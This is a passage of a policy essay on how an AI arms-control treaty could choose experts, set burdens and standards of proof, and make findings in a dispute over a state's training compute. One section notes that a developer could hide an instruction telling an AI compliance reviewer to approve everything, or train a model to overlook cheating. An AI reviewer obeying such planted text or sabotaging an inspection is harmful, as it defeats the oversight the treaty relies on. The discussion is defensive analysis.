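An engineer who works for State A's developer could lose their job over an unwelcome finding. Many AI employees also hold shares in their company, or will receive them if they stay, so a finding that stopped a training run could cost them a lot of money. Employees who leave can sell their shares, though this may take time if the company is private.

Research funding can affect the independence of experts who have never worked for an AI developer. Industry pays for much of AI research, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A professor may need a company's grants, chips or early access to its models, and may hope that it will hire her students.

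Nationality matters because a government can pressure its citizens, and because its rival will assume that it does. A security clearance creates a stronger tie. An expert who holds one may know secret facts about the case that they cannot share with the rest of the panel, and may be unemployable at home if the government withdraws the clearance.

A future job is the hardest tie to disclose, because the expert may not yet know where the next offer will come from. A ban on working for developers after a case, like the one that could protect State A's code, would help, but the treaty would have to provide enough pay for experts to accept it. Published opinions are less of a problem, because the WTO's ruling on the hormone experts would exclude people who had to judge criticism of their own work, but not everyone with a known view.

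### Three existing panels

The United Nations, the British government and the European Union have each set up a group of AI experts. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and first met in March 2026. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair this review of research on the safety of advanced AI, and an international panel advises him. The EU's scientific panel helps enforce the AI Act, whose Articles 68 and 90 set out the panel's main rules.

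| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Candidates answer an open call, governments may nominate, and the Secretary-General proposes a list | Governments and international organisations nominate the advisers | Specialists apply |
| Who appoints | The General Assembly | Britain chose the chair | The European Commission |
| What members disclose | Financial, professional and personal conflicts, before and after appointment | No treaty sets a duty | A public declaration of interests |
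| What it may do | Summarise research once a year and write shorter briefs, without prescribing policy | Summarise research | Advise the EU's AI Office and alert it to a risky model |

The UN General Assembly set the UN panel's rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote. But when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach". The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour, the Inquirer reported.

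Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying that this person helped run a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject one without withholding its vote from the other 39. A treaty that relies on experts should let governments object to them individually.

In November 2026 a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft resolution on AI that dealt partly with support for the panel. The vote is a poor measure of the panel's popularity. The European Union complained that the text tried to influence a separate UN process, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

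The panel's limits on membership also don't cover some of the ties that would matter in a dispute. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, but the Council on Foreign Relations found that four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology firms. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names two of them, a French director at Google DeepMind and an Ethiopian scientist at Microsoft, and a nationality limit would not count either as American.

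Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* notes that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while at the UN's climate panel a committee reviews declarations in confidence. It also questions the AI panel's funding, which comes from three rich governments and a private fund linked to technology wealth. In a treaty dispute, the parties should at least see the full declarations, because they have the strongest motive to find what a candidate left out.

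Bengio, who chairs the safety report, is also one of the UN panel's two leaders, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Guterres recorded in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN had more than 2,600 candidates, so Bengio's two roles do not necessarily mean that suitable people are scarce. Governments may prefer famous scientists. A less famous engineer with fewer commitments would probably be better for checking a data centre's logs.

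### Could a panel that summarises science judge a state?

The UN panel lacks the inspectors that State A's case would require. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so State A could place the training run outside that mandate by calling it military. The panel will not set rules or enforce standards (UN News, 2026).

A panel on State A would also have to agree on whether the evidence put the run above the limit, below it or too close to it to tell, whereas scientists who summarise research can simply report that specialists disagree. The losing government would then examine every member's past. The resolution that created the UN panel did not set out its working methods, and Britain urged the members to agree on how they would handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure.

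A government that objects to the panel's existence is unlikely to accept the panel's finding against one of the country's own companies. Judging such cases could also damage the panel's main work, since governments might start choosing nominees for their loyalty. The panel could more safely advise on test methods or on the qualifications experts need, and leave individual cases to another body.

The EU panel comes closer to making an accusation, since it may send the AI Office a formal alert if it has reason to suspect that a particular model poses a concrete risk. But the alert concerns a company's model, not a state's conduct, and the Commission decides how to respond. The United States and China have no say in who sits on the panel, so neither has much reason to accept its judgement in a dispute between them.

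### How each way of choosing can fail

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, both governments must approve the inspectors who visit a suspected site. The inspected state has 24 hours to open the site, so the treaty's technical body would keep lists of inspectors approved in advance. Without such a list, a guilty state could reject one candidate after another while it deleted the evidence. Even with a list, it could still reject everyone except people it expected to be lenient or not very good at the job.

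**Equal national quotas.** The same draft has the United States and China supply auditors to work inside high-risk organisations. This gives each government someone it trusts, but a panel with two experts from each side may split evenly. A fifth member could break the tie, but the outcome would then depend on who appointed that person.

Drawing experts at random from a standing list prevents either government from choosing a friendly expert for a particular case, but the draw may miss the people with the right skills. If 20 of the 60 people on a list can interpret a training log, a randomly drawn panel of three has a 29 per cent chance of including nobody who can read State A's log.

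**Experts from third countries.** Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that a country with leading AI companies might be lenient with them, or use an inspection to spy on their competitors. It recommends Australia, which has no such companies, but concedes that China would not see an American ally as neutral. Australia also has commercial ties, since its AI Safety Institute has an agreement to test models jointly with Anthropic. The larger problem is lack of experience, because people learn to run very large training jobs mostly at the companies that do them. Third countries could train specialists in their own data centres, but they would need to start years before the first dispute.

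Former staff of AI companies have the right experience. A waiting period before they serve lets them sell their shares and lose touch with their old employer's plans, but it also makes their knowledge out of date. A six-month wait, with a permanent ban on cases about a former employer, might be a better compromise than two years away from the whole field.

### Striking names from a list of twelve

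Suppose State A's case needs three experts and the treaty organisation offers twelve candidates. Each government strikes four, and a random draw picks three of the remaining four. Suppose also that both governments know which side each candidate is likely to favour.

| | Lean towards State A | Neutral | Lean towards the rival | Left after the strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced list | 4 | 4 | 4 | Four neutral |
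| Unbalanced list | 2 | 4 | 6 | Two neutral, two leaning towards the rival |

With the balanced list, each government strikes the other's four friends and the panel is neutral. With the unbalanced list, State A uses all its strikes and two of the rival's friends remain. The rival needs only two strikes to remove State A's friends and uses the rest on neutral candidates. Every possible panel then has at least one member who leans towards the rival, and half of the possible panels have two, which is a majority. Whoever writes the list therefore has more influence over the panel than either government has through its strikes.

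A government can use its strikes to remove skilled experts as well as biased ones. If only three of the twelve have run a large training job, a guilty State A could remove them all with three of its four strikes. The organisation could prevent this by dividing the names into three groups of four, one each for training engineers, specialists in chips and power, and people who detect tampering with computer records. Each government would strike one name from every group, and a draw would decide between the remaining two. State A could still remove the best training engineer, but not all four.

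### Experts who depend on an employer

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported hearing that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, but said that talking to METR was the job. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

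Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, and a company needs to protect its secrets. But by both accounts, the employer decides what its researchers may tell an evaluator and can dismiss them if it thinks they have said too much. A developer's employee on loan to a treaty panel would be in the same position. The treaty organisation should therefore pay its experts itself, for a fixed term, and require them to leave their jobs first.

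Scher and colleagues would forbid retaliation against people who report violations in good faith, and cancel any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting. This would protect an engineer who revealed a hidden training run. It is less clear that it would protect an expert who concluded that State A had complied when the expert's own government wanted the opposite finding. Experts should be protected whatever they conclude.

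### Could AI systems do part of the assessment?

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) proposes that AI systems screen the code of high-risk organisations and report only what is relevant to compliance. An AI reviewer could read all of State A's logs in the time a person takes to read a few pages. Inspectors could also erase its working memory afterwards, whereas a human engineer would remember what they had read.

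AI models' lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle. In mid-2025 Schons and colleagues gave their three-day trial to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and every run scored between 30 and 40 per cent. Newer models can handle much longer tasks.

An AI reviewer would be hard to trust. Scher warns that inspectors would need to know that the review took place every time, that nobody could manipulate the reviewer and that it was not trying to sabotage the inspection. For example, State A's developer might hide a sentence in its code telling the reviewer to approve everything. The strongest models also come from American and Chinese companies, so each government would suspect the other country's models. Both sides could examine the same model if anyone could download it, but its developer could still have trained it to overlook a certain kind of cheating, and they might not find this.

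As in Cankaya's design for reruns, each government could instead use its own AI model to review the same records, and human experts could examine whatever either model flagged. If each model missed one violation in ten, and their mistakes were independent, only one violation in a hundred would be missed by both. But models that learned from similar data may well miss the same violations, so the combined miss rate could be much closer to one in ten. The panel should measure that rate by testing the models on altered practice records, as it would for laboratories.

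AI reviewers would be most useful for finding evidence that people can then check. For example, if a reviewer flags two log entries that conflict about the same hour, an expert from either country can examine those entries, regardless of who made the reviewer. A report saying only that the log is probably false would be less useful, because the panel would have to rely on a reviewer whose independence is in doubt.

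## Who must prove what, and how certain must the finding be?

Even well-chosen experts may finish an investigation fairly sure, but not certain, that State A broke its limit. The outcome then depends partly on which side has the burden of proof, meaning that it must prove a disputed fact or lose on that fact. It also depends on the standard of proof, which is how certain a decision-maker must be before treating a fact as established. Suppose the experts put the chance of a breach at 80 per cent and the treaty requires 95 per cent certainty. State A wins if its rival has to prove the breach, but loses on the same evidence if it has to prove its own compliance.

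A party can be under pressure to answer good evidence without bearing the burden of proof. The Gambia accused Myanmar at the International Court of Justice of genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Myanmar's lawyers complained that The Gambia's list of signs of genocidal intent would force Myanmar to prove that it had no such intent. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026) answered that Myanmar had no duty to prove anything. If Myanmar stayed silent, it would be more likely to lose, but the judges would still have to examine The Gambia's evidence and reject the claim if that evidence was too weak. State A would be in the same position if it ignored its rival's estimate.

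### How certain other bodies have to be

International bodies usually describe their standards in words, and what a finding allows them to do varies as much as the wording.

| Body | Wording | What the finding permits |
|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice, gravest charges | "Fully conclusive" evidence | A binding ruling that a state committed genocide, for example |
| International Court of Justice, failure to prevent or punish genocide | A "high level of certainty" | A binding ruling on those duties |
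| Chemical weapons investigators | "Reasonable grounds" to believe | A report naming those responsible, which member states or courts may act on |
| WTO panel | A first-impression (prima facie) case | The other side must answer or risk losing the point |
| Nuclear inspectorate's Board | Inspectors are "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons | A report to the UN Security Council, without a finding that any material has |

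In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the two sides disagreed about the standard of proof. Bosnia wanted the balance of probabilities because it was alleging a breach of a treaty, not a crime. Serbia wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice (2007) chose the demanding standards in the table. State A and its rival could have a similar disagreement if State A called a secret training run a very grave charge and its rival called it a breach of a technical limit.

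The Court also gave no weight to some rulings that judges at the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had made before reaching a verdict, because the judges had applied a lower standard of proof. In 2005 they refused to dismiss a genocide charge against the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik halfway through his trial, because the prosecution's evidence could have supported a conviction. A year later, after hearing the whole case, they found him not guilty of genocide.

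An AI court should be equally careful with an inspectorate's report. The OPCW investigators who blamed the Syrian air force for the attack on Douma needed only "a sufficient and reliable body of information". They called their factual findings "intrinsically different" from legal ones, and tried to keep their records in a form that other bodies could use later. Myanmar's lawyers said a UN fact-finding mission had not met the standard of proof for genocide, as van den Berg reported for Reuters. Before examining the events, the judges in the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) considered how much weight the mission's reports deserved. A "reasonable grounds" finding against State A would justify a hearing, but the court should examine the inspectorate's records itself.

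The WTO's standard mostly determines when the accused has to respond. In a dispute over American limits on imports of Indian wool shirts, India had to establish a presumption that the limits broke the rules before the United States had to offer a rebuttal, according to SUNS's *Appellate Body Upholds Panel Ruling on ATC* (1997). India won, but it remained unclear how strong this initial, or "prima facie", case must be. Barcelo (2008), in *Burden of Proof, Prima Facie Case and Presumption into WTO Dispute Settlement*, warned that a future panel might take the phrase to require overwhelming proof.

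The International Court of Justice doesn't apply a consistent standard of proof either. Bills (2025), in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, found that the court rarely explains its choice of standard. It tends to demand stronger proof when the allegation is grave and to be more flexible in other cases, such as boundary disputes.

Even judges who agree on a standard may apply it differently. On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, its first such ruling against any state, according to *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (ABC News, 2026). All the judges accepted that genocidal intent had to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. The six dissenters thought forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain what Myanmar's forces did, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*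 (2026). The lawyer Marko Milanovic argues in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the majority kept the old standard but assessed the evidence more flexibly than the Court had before.

A percentage would not have settled that disagreement, because it was about intent, which nobody can measure. But training compute is a quantity, so experts can calculate how likely it is that State A exceeded its limit.

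### The chance that State A broke its limit

The rival government estimated State A's run at 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above the limit of 10²⁴, by assuming a utilisation of 40 per cent. The estimate is a product of several numbers, so we express its error as a factor. With a typical error factor of 1.5, about two-thirds of estimates fall within that factor of the truth, and an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. More precisely, the error in the estimate's natural logarithm is normally distributed (bell-shaped), with a standard deviation of ln 1.5. We also assume that no other evidence favours either side.

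The first step is to work out how many standard deviations separate the estimate from the limit:

gap = ln(estimate ÷ limit) ÷ ln(error factor)

gap = ln(1.4) ÷ ln(1.5) = 0.336 ÷ 0.405 = 0.83

In a normal distribution, about 80 per cent of the values lie below a point 0.83 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of a breach is about 80 per cent.

If inspectors then check the logs and reach the same estimate with an error factor of only 1.1, the gap grows to 0.336 ÷ 0.095 = 3.53 standard deviations, and the chance of a breach exceeds 99.9 per cent.

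Experts can also work backwards from the certainty they need. For 95 per cent, the gap must be 1.645 standard deviations. At the larger error factor, the estimate would have to be

10²⁴ × 1.5^1.645 ≈ 1.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or nearly twice the limit. With inspected logs, 1.17 × 10²⁴ would be enough.

Other evidence can change these results a great deal. A probability of 80 per cent means odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of a breach. If only one in ten past suspicions like this one proved correct, the odds were 1 to 9 before anyone made an estimate. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 4 to 9, or a probability of about 30 per cent. A tip from an independent source, of a kind three times more likely to arrive if State A had broken the limit than if it had not, would instead raise the 4 to 1 odds to about 12 to 1.

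| Situation | Chance of a breach, error factor 1.5 | Chance of a breach, error factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No other evidence | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Only one similar suspicion in ten proved correct | 30% | 99.8% |
| An independent tip, three times as likely after a breach | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| The estimate is a third too high because of a bias | 55% | 70% |

Good logs make prior suspicions almost irrelevant, which is useful when two governments start with very different opinions of each other. However, they do not protect against bias in the estimate. If the real utilisation was 30 per cent, the rival should have estimated 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP, barely over the limit. Inspecting the logs should reveal a wrong utilisation figure, but a faulty meter or falsified records could cause an equally large error.

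Bias is especially misleading when several governments share it. Suppose four governments make separate estimates that average 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each with an error factor of 1.5. If their errors are independent, the chance of a breach rises to 95 per cent. If they all took the 40 per cent figure from the same source, and that figure causes most of the error, the chance stays close to 80 per cent. American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests had the same problem.

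### When is the evidence strong enough to act?

An 80 per cent chance of a breach may or may not be enough, depending on the harm that each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the probability of a breach, F the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of a missed breach, with both costs in the same units. Declaring a breach has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because State A may be innocent. Declaring nothing has an expected cost of p × M. The treaty body should therefore treat the breach as established when

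p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false accusation and a missed breach are equally harmful, any probability of a breach above 50 per cent is enough for a finding. If a false accusation is four times as harmful, the body needs a probability above 80 per cent. State A's case would be almost exactly at that threshold.

The harms also depend on how the treaty body plans to respond. An unnecessary inspection is a nuisance and may expose some secrets. An unnecessary pause delays a developer, perhaps by two months, but the treaty body can lift it. Wrongly imposed sanctions can damage an economy, provoke retaliation and drive the accused state out of the treaty. M should include only the harm that the response could prevent. Sanctions may prevent little harm if the developer has already built and copied the model, though they might discourage the next breach.

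The costs in this table are invented, but they show how far apart the requirements could be.

| Response | F | M | Certainty needed | Estimate needed, error factor 1.5 | Estimate needed, error factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for access | 1 | 9 | 10% | 5.9 × 10²³ | 8.9 × 10²³ |
| Temporary pause | 3 | 2 | 60% | 1.11 × 10²⁴ | 1.02 × 10²⁴ |
| Sanctions | 19 | 1 | 95% | 1.95 × 10²⁴ | 1.17 × 10²⁴ |

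The rival's estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁴ would justify a request for access and a pause, but not sanctions. Access is also worthwhile because the logs would probably either clear State A or raise the chance of a breach well above 95 per cent. The formula leaves out the option of waiting for that evidence.

Governments would disagree about F and M. A government that thinks a forbidden model could cause a catastrophe would set M very high, and might order a pause at only a 10 per cent chance of a breach. A government that sees AI mainly as an industry would want much stronger evidence. How much doubt to accept is a political judgement, as Daley writes of the 1963 test-ban talks, and experts have no special authority to make it.

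The parties should therefore agree on the percentages before any dispute and apply them to every member. If the treaty body recalculated F for each case, a powerful state could threaten severe retaliation, which would make falsely accusing it more harmful. The body would then need stronger proof to find against that state than against a weak one.

### Should the accuser or the developer have to prove its case?

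International courts usually require whoever asserts a fact to prove it. This protects State A from having to answer every rumour and makes it harder for its rival to use accusations to obtain secrets. But State A holds nearly all the evidence about its training runs, so a rival might be right and still have nothing better than an outside estimate that could be off by a factor of 1.5.

Some people would therefore make the developer show that it complied. The developer already has the logs, checkpoints and meter readings, so it can prove compliance far more easily than a foreign government can prove a violation. The rule would also give developers a reason to keep good records.

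Which side bears the burden of proof matters a great deal when measurement is poor. At a 95 per cent standard and an error factor of 1.5, the accuser could prove a breach only with an estimate above 1.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and State A could prove compliance only with one below 5.1 × 10²³. If the estimate fell between those figures, the side with the burden would lose. With an error factor of 1.1, that range would shrink to between 8.5 × 10²³ and 1.17 × 10²⁴.

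Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice to reverse the burden of proof on some points because Serbia had blacked out parts of its military records, but the Court kept the usual rule. The Court was more flexible in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo*, about a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled. The judges said that the burden varies with the type of fact in dispute. Someone who claims that officials denied him certain procedural rights usually can't prove that something did not happen, but the officials can usually produce documents showing that they followed the procedure. Guinea still needed evidence for its other allegations, and the Court found nothing to support its claim that Diallo had received death threats in detention.

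An AI treaty could divide the burden in a similar way. Daley describes a model agreement between the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above a certain size unless the developer declared them in advance and allowed monitoring. If State A says it declared a run, it can produce the declaration. It can also account for the chips at a known site, since their number is limited and their owner knows how they were used.

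State A would find it much harder to prove that it has no secret data centre. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of one before anyone looks, and that a thorough search would find it 70 per cent of the time. One unsuccessful search reduces the chance to about 3 per cent, and a second reduces it to about 1 per cent. But the 1 per cent figure assumes the second search could find what the first one missed. A site hidden well enough to escape one search might escape them all, so the chance could stay near 3 per cent however many searches followed. If the treaty required 99 per cent certainty that there was no such site, an innocent state might never be able to satisfy it.

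State B would have the same trouble proving that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since no number of failed attempts to elicit one can completely rule it out. The treaty could more reasonably require State B to show that it ran the agreed tests and reported the results.

The accuser should first have to present a case strong enough to justify a request for access, and then prove the breach. The developer should have to produce the records that the treaty requires it to keep. If it refuses, the court could draw an adverse inference or find a separate breach of the duty to cooperate. An accident might destroy an honest developer's records, so the treaty should require copies in several places and prompt notice of any loss.

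### Staying below the limit

State A declared 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, 4 per cent below the limit of 10²⁴. Even if that figure is exactly right, an outside estimate with an error factor of 1.5 would have a 46 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. An estimate based on inspected logs would still have about a one in three chance. An estimate slightly above the limit would not prove a breach, but it could easily start a dispute.

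A developer can avoid most such disputes by leaving a safety margin. If outsiders can measure only to within a factor of 1.5, State A would have to train with no more than 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP, giving up almost half its allowance, to keep the chance of an estimate above 10²⁴ down to 5 per cent. If it opened its logs, it could train with up to 8.5 × 10²³. Developers would therefore have a reason to be transparent, since better measurement would let them safely build larger models.

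The treaty's drafters might also want a margin, for the opposite reason. If the accuser must be 95 per cent certain and has only an outside estimate, a state that secretly trains with 1.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP has an even chance of avoiding a finding of breach. To have an even chance of proving a breach by a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the drafters would need to set the legal limit at about 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

A lower limit would restrict honest states as well as cheats, and governments may be unwilling to give up so much computing because of poor instruments. They could instead keep the limit at 10²⁴ and require every developer to open its logs for runs above 5.1 × 10²³. Refusing to open the logs would be a breach, but a run between the two figures would not. The treaty should also give a figure for any tolerated overrun, which the nuclear powers failed to do for their testing limit.

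### What the experts' report should contain

The report should give the estimate, its range and the assumptions behind it. In State A's case, experts working only from outside information might report 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with a 90 per cent range from 7.2 × 10²³ to 2.7 × 10²⁴. If they could inspect the logs, the range would be 1.20 to 1.64 × 10²⁴. A reader could then see that only the second range lies entirely above the limit.

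Experts should keep the measurement separate from their other reasons for suspicion or trust. If they quietly lower their figure because State A has a good reputation, and the judges then take that reputation into account, it counts twice. The report could state the probability of a breach from the measurement alone and show how different starting odds would change it. The judges could then choose starting odds based on their own view of the tip or the past record. They should say which odds they used, because the choice might decide the case.

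A single probability can hide a disagreement. Suppose three experts assume 40 per cent utilisation and calculate an 80 per cent chance of a breach, while a fourth thinks the software reached only 30 per cent and calculates 55 per cent. Reporting only the average, about 74 per cent, would make it look as if all four had moderate doubts, when they actually disagree about the utilisation figure, which a test could check. The report should publish both calculations and describe that test.

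Experts should treat innocent explanations the same way. Klamberg (2026) writes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that courts need a way to test whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation, and whether that explanation really excludes the alleged intent. State A might say that its chips served customers for three days. The experts should report whether customer records support this, and how much computing it would remove from the estimate. The explanation might be true and still leave the run over the limit, for example if the chips spent only a few hours of that time handling requests.

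## Should an expert finding bind the parties, and how quickly must it come?

Suppose experts inspect State A's logs and report a range for the compute used that lies entirely above the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If State A's government disagrees, the treaty has to specify whether the finding still binds it. The treaty also has to set a deadline for the finding, because even a correct report is of little use if the developer has already finished the model and copied it.

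### Advice, default or decision

A treaty could make the experts' report advisory. Governments would accept this most readily, and experts could be frank about their doubts because no party would automatically lose the dispute on their findings. The political body could also take into account any intelligence that the experts never saw. An advisory report suits State B's case best, since a test score leaves so much room for judgement.

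The treaty could instead let the finding stand unless a political body rejects it by a deadline. That body could not then block an unwelcome finding by never voting on it, but it could still correct an obvious mistake. How well this protects findings depends on how many votes a rejection takes. WTO members adopt a panel's report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, which almost never happens. If one government could reject a finding alone, the finding would be little more than advice to that government.

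A binding decision would end the argument over the disputed number. It would also help an innocent state, because its rival could not keep repeating an accusation that the experts had dismissed. No government would have to vote against an ally to establish a fact, and the political body could still choose the response. But a binding mistake is hard to undo, so governments would fight harder over what the experts may decide.

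### Engineers who can overrule governments

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divides a river system between India and Pakistan. India may build hydroelectric dams on the western rivers before they reach Pakistan, but the treaty limits how much water those dams can hold back. A neutral expert, who is a highly qualified engineer, can make a final decision on any question on an agreed list. A court of arbitration, made up of lawyers and engineers, can make final decisions on wider disputes.

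In 2005 Pakistan challenged the design of Baglihar, an Indian dam on the Chenab. The World Bank, which appoints the neutral expert, chose a Swiss engineer, Raymond Lafitte, who ruled in February 2007. He accepted India's gated spillways, which Pakistan had opposed. But he told India to lower the top of the dam, raise the intakes for its turbines and cut the water it could store for generating power from 37.5 million to about 32.6 million cubic metres. Both governments accepted the decision.

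Part of Lafitte's decision led to a later dispute. He had approved deep outlets that India could use to flush out silt by drawing down the reservoir. Pakistan feared such outlets would give India too much control over the river, and asked a court of arbitration whether the treaty allowed this kind of flushing at other dams. In 2013 the court ruled that it did not. Whether the treaty permits flushing is a question of interpretation, unlike the engineering question of whether flushing removes silt.

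The two governments then disagreed about who should hear the next case. In August 2016 Pakistan requested a court of arbitration on two more Indian dams, Kishenganga and Ratle, and in October India requested a neutral expert on largely the same questions. The World Bank paused both appointments that December and lifted the pause only in 2022, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025). Both cases then went ahead, and the court and the expert, Michel Lino, each concluded that they had authority to decide. ThePrint reported that India took part in Lino's case but boycotted the court, which it calls "illegally constituted".

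### Who decides what is technical?

The six-year pause happened because the treaty listed technical questions but had no quick way to settle whether a dispute belonged on the list. An AI treaty would need an official who must appoint the experts within days and cannot pause the process.

In August 2025 the court of arbitration said that its interpretation of the treaty binds later experts. It also said that an expert's decision binds both governments and any later court, but only on the listed questions and only for the dam in dispute.

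The court has since decided how to calculate the water a dam may store, a question its own announcement called "technical". According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), India must base the calculation on a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" projection of the plant's generating capacity, not one chosen to inflate the storage. Lino still has to apply that rule to the designs in front of him.

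The same division of work would suit State A's failed training attempt. Here the experts would not have to wait for the court, because they could report one total with the attempt and one without it. The court's ruling would then determine which total applied.

Annex VIII of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea offers a narrower kind of binding decision. It provides for arbitration by specialists in fisheries, the marine environment, marine research or shipping. Two governments can also ask these specialists only to establish the facts, and the findings are then conclusive between the governments unless they agree otherwise. The specialists can add recommendations if both governments ask for them, but these are not binding.

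An Annex VIII inquiry would suit a dispute over training compute, since the specialists could determine how much was used and leave the governments to negotiate what to do about it. However, no case under Annex VIII is publicly known. One likely reason is that both governments have to agree to the inquiry after the dispute has begun, when at least one of them may expect the facts to hurt it. States joining an AI treaty should consent to such inquiries when they sign.

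### Pouring concrete while the expert deliberates

In April 2025, after an attack in Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced it was holding the Indus treaty "in abeyance". It asked Lino to suspend the case, which India had started. He refused because a suspension would have let one party decide when the proceedings stopped and resumed, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Developments since the Issuance of the Decision on Competence* (2026). India withdrew, and that November Lino held a five-day meeting in Vienna with only Pakistan present.

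Meanwhile India was building the Ratle dam. Pakistan had asked Lino to seek India's promise not to pour concrete for part of the spillway until he had revisited the site. He replied that the treaty let him run the proceedings but not stop construction. He could only warn India that it might have to alter finished work.

Pakistan then asked for an early decision on some of the dam's features. Lino refused this too, in December 2025. The features affect one another, so an early ruling might overlook something and "fatally compromise the quality" of his decision. He thought gaining a few months did not justify the risk. At the time, he expected to finish around the end of January 2027.

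On 31 August 2026 the court of arbitration took two steps that Lino could not: it ruled that the treaty was still in force, and it ordered India not to pour concrete at Ratle above specified levels until 90 days after his decision. Ahmed and Saaliq (2026) reported in *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* that his decision is now due in July 2027. That will be almost five years after his appointment.

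India's foreign ministry replied that the ruling "will have no effect" on India's projects (Bhutta, *Hague court upends India's IWT move*, 2026). India's terms were still unchanged in October, according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026).

Lino's caution is reasonable for a dam, because engineers can alter concrete, though at great expense. The same caution would be much riskier for an AI model. If State A finishes a forbidden model and copies it, nobody can be sure that a later order to delete it has worked. Whoever makes the technical finding in an AI dispute should therefore have the power to order a temporary pause, or immediate access to someone who does.

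### What the draft agreement would do

The draft Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 creates no independent panel to settle disputes. A state with a concern notifies the accused state, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this does not resolve the concern, the accuser can go to the Executive Council, which at first consists of only the United States and China. The Council can choose to have the technical body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The Council then decides whether there was a violation, and can call for sanctions or require the state to give up AI hardware.

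An earlier draft, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has the same deadlines but a different council. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which both drafts rely, differs from both.

| | November 2025 draft | Earlier draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China, with room for others | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | 41 states |
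| Time to explain | 5 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| Challenge inspection | Goes ahead if every council member agrees | Goes ahead if a majority agrees | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object within 12 hours |

Suppose State A is the United States or China. Under the November draft, it could veto the inspection of its own data centre, because nothing excludes the accused from voting. It could then veto a ruling that it had broken the agreement, or an order from the technical body to pause a run. It could also use its veto to protect a friendly third country.

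The draft is much stricter about declared runs, since either country's inspectors can prevent one from starting by refusing to sign. But when one of the two countries suspects the other of a hidden run, disagreement stops the investigation.

The earlier draft would be better at finding the facts, since eight of the 15 members could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site. But the two governments might refuse to join on those terms, and Scher and colleagues think no agreement is viable without them. The chemical weapons rule might be a workable compromise. Under that rule, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An AI council would need more than two members to use this rule, because otherwise nobody would be eligible to vote.

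Even after a veto, the November draft would let a state take "Protective Actions" on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The draft presumes that unauthorised development above its limits has that aim, so a disagreement over State A's utilisation could be used to justify sabotaging its data centre. Scher and colleagues hope the dispute procedure will be quick enough for states to wait for a ruling, but their draft sets no deadline for the Council to give one.

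### One training run, day by day

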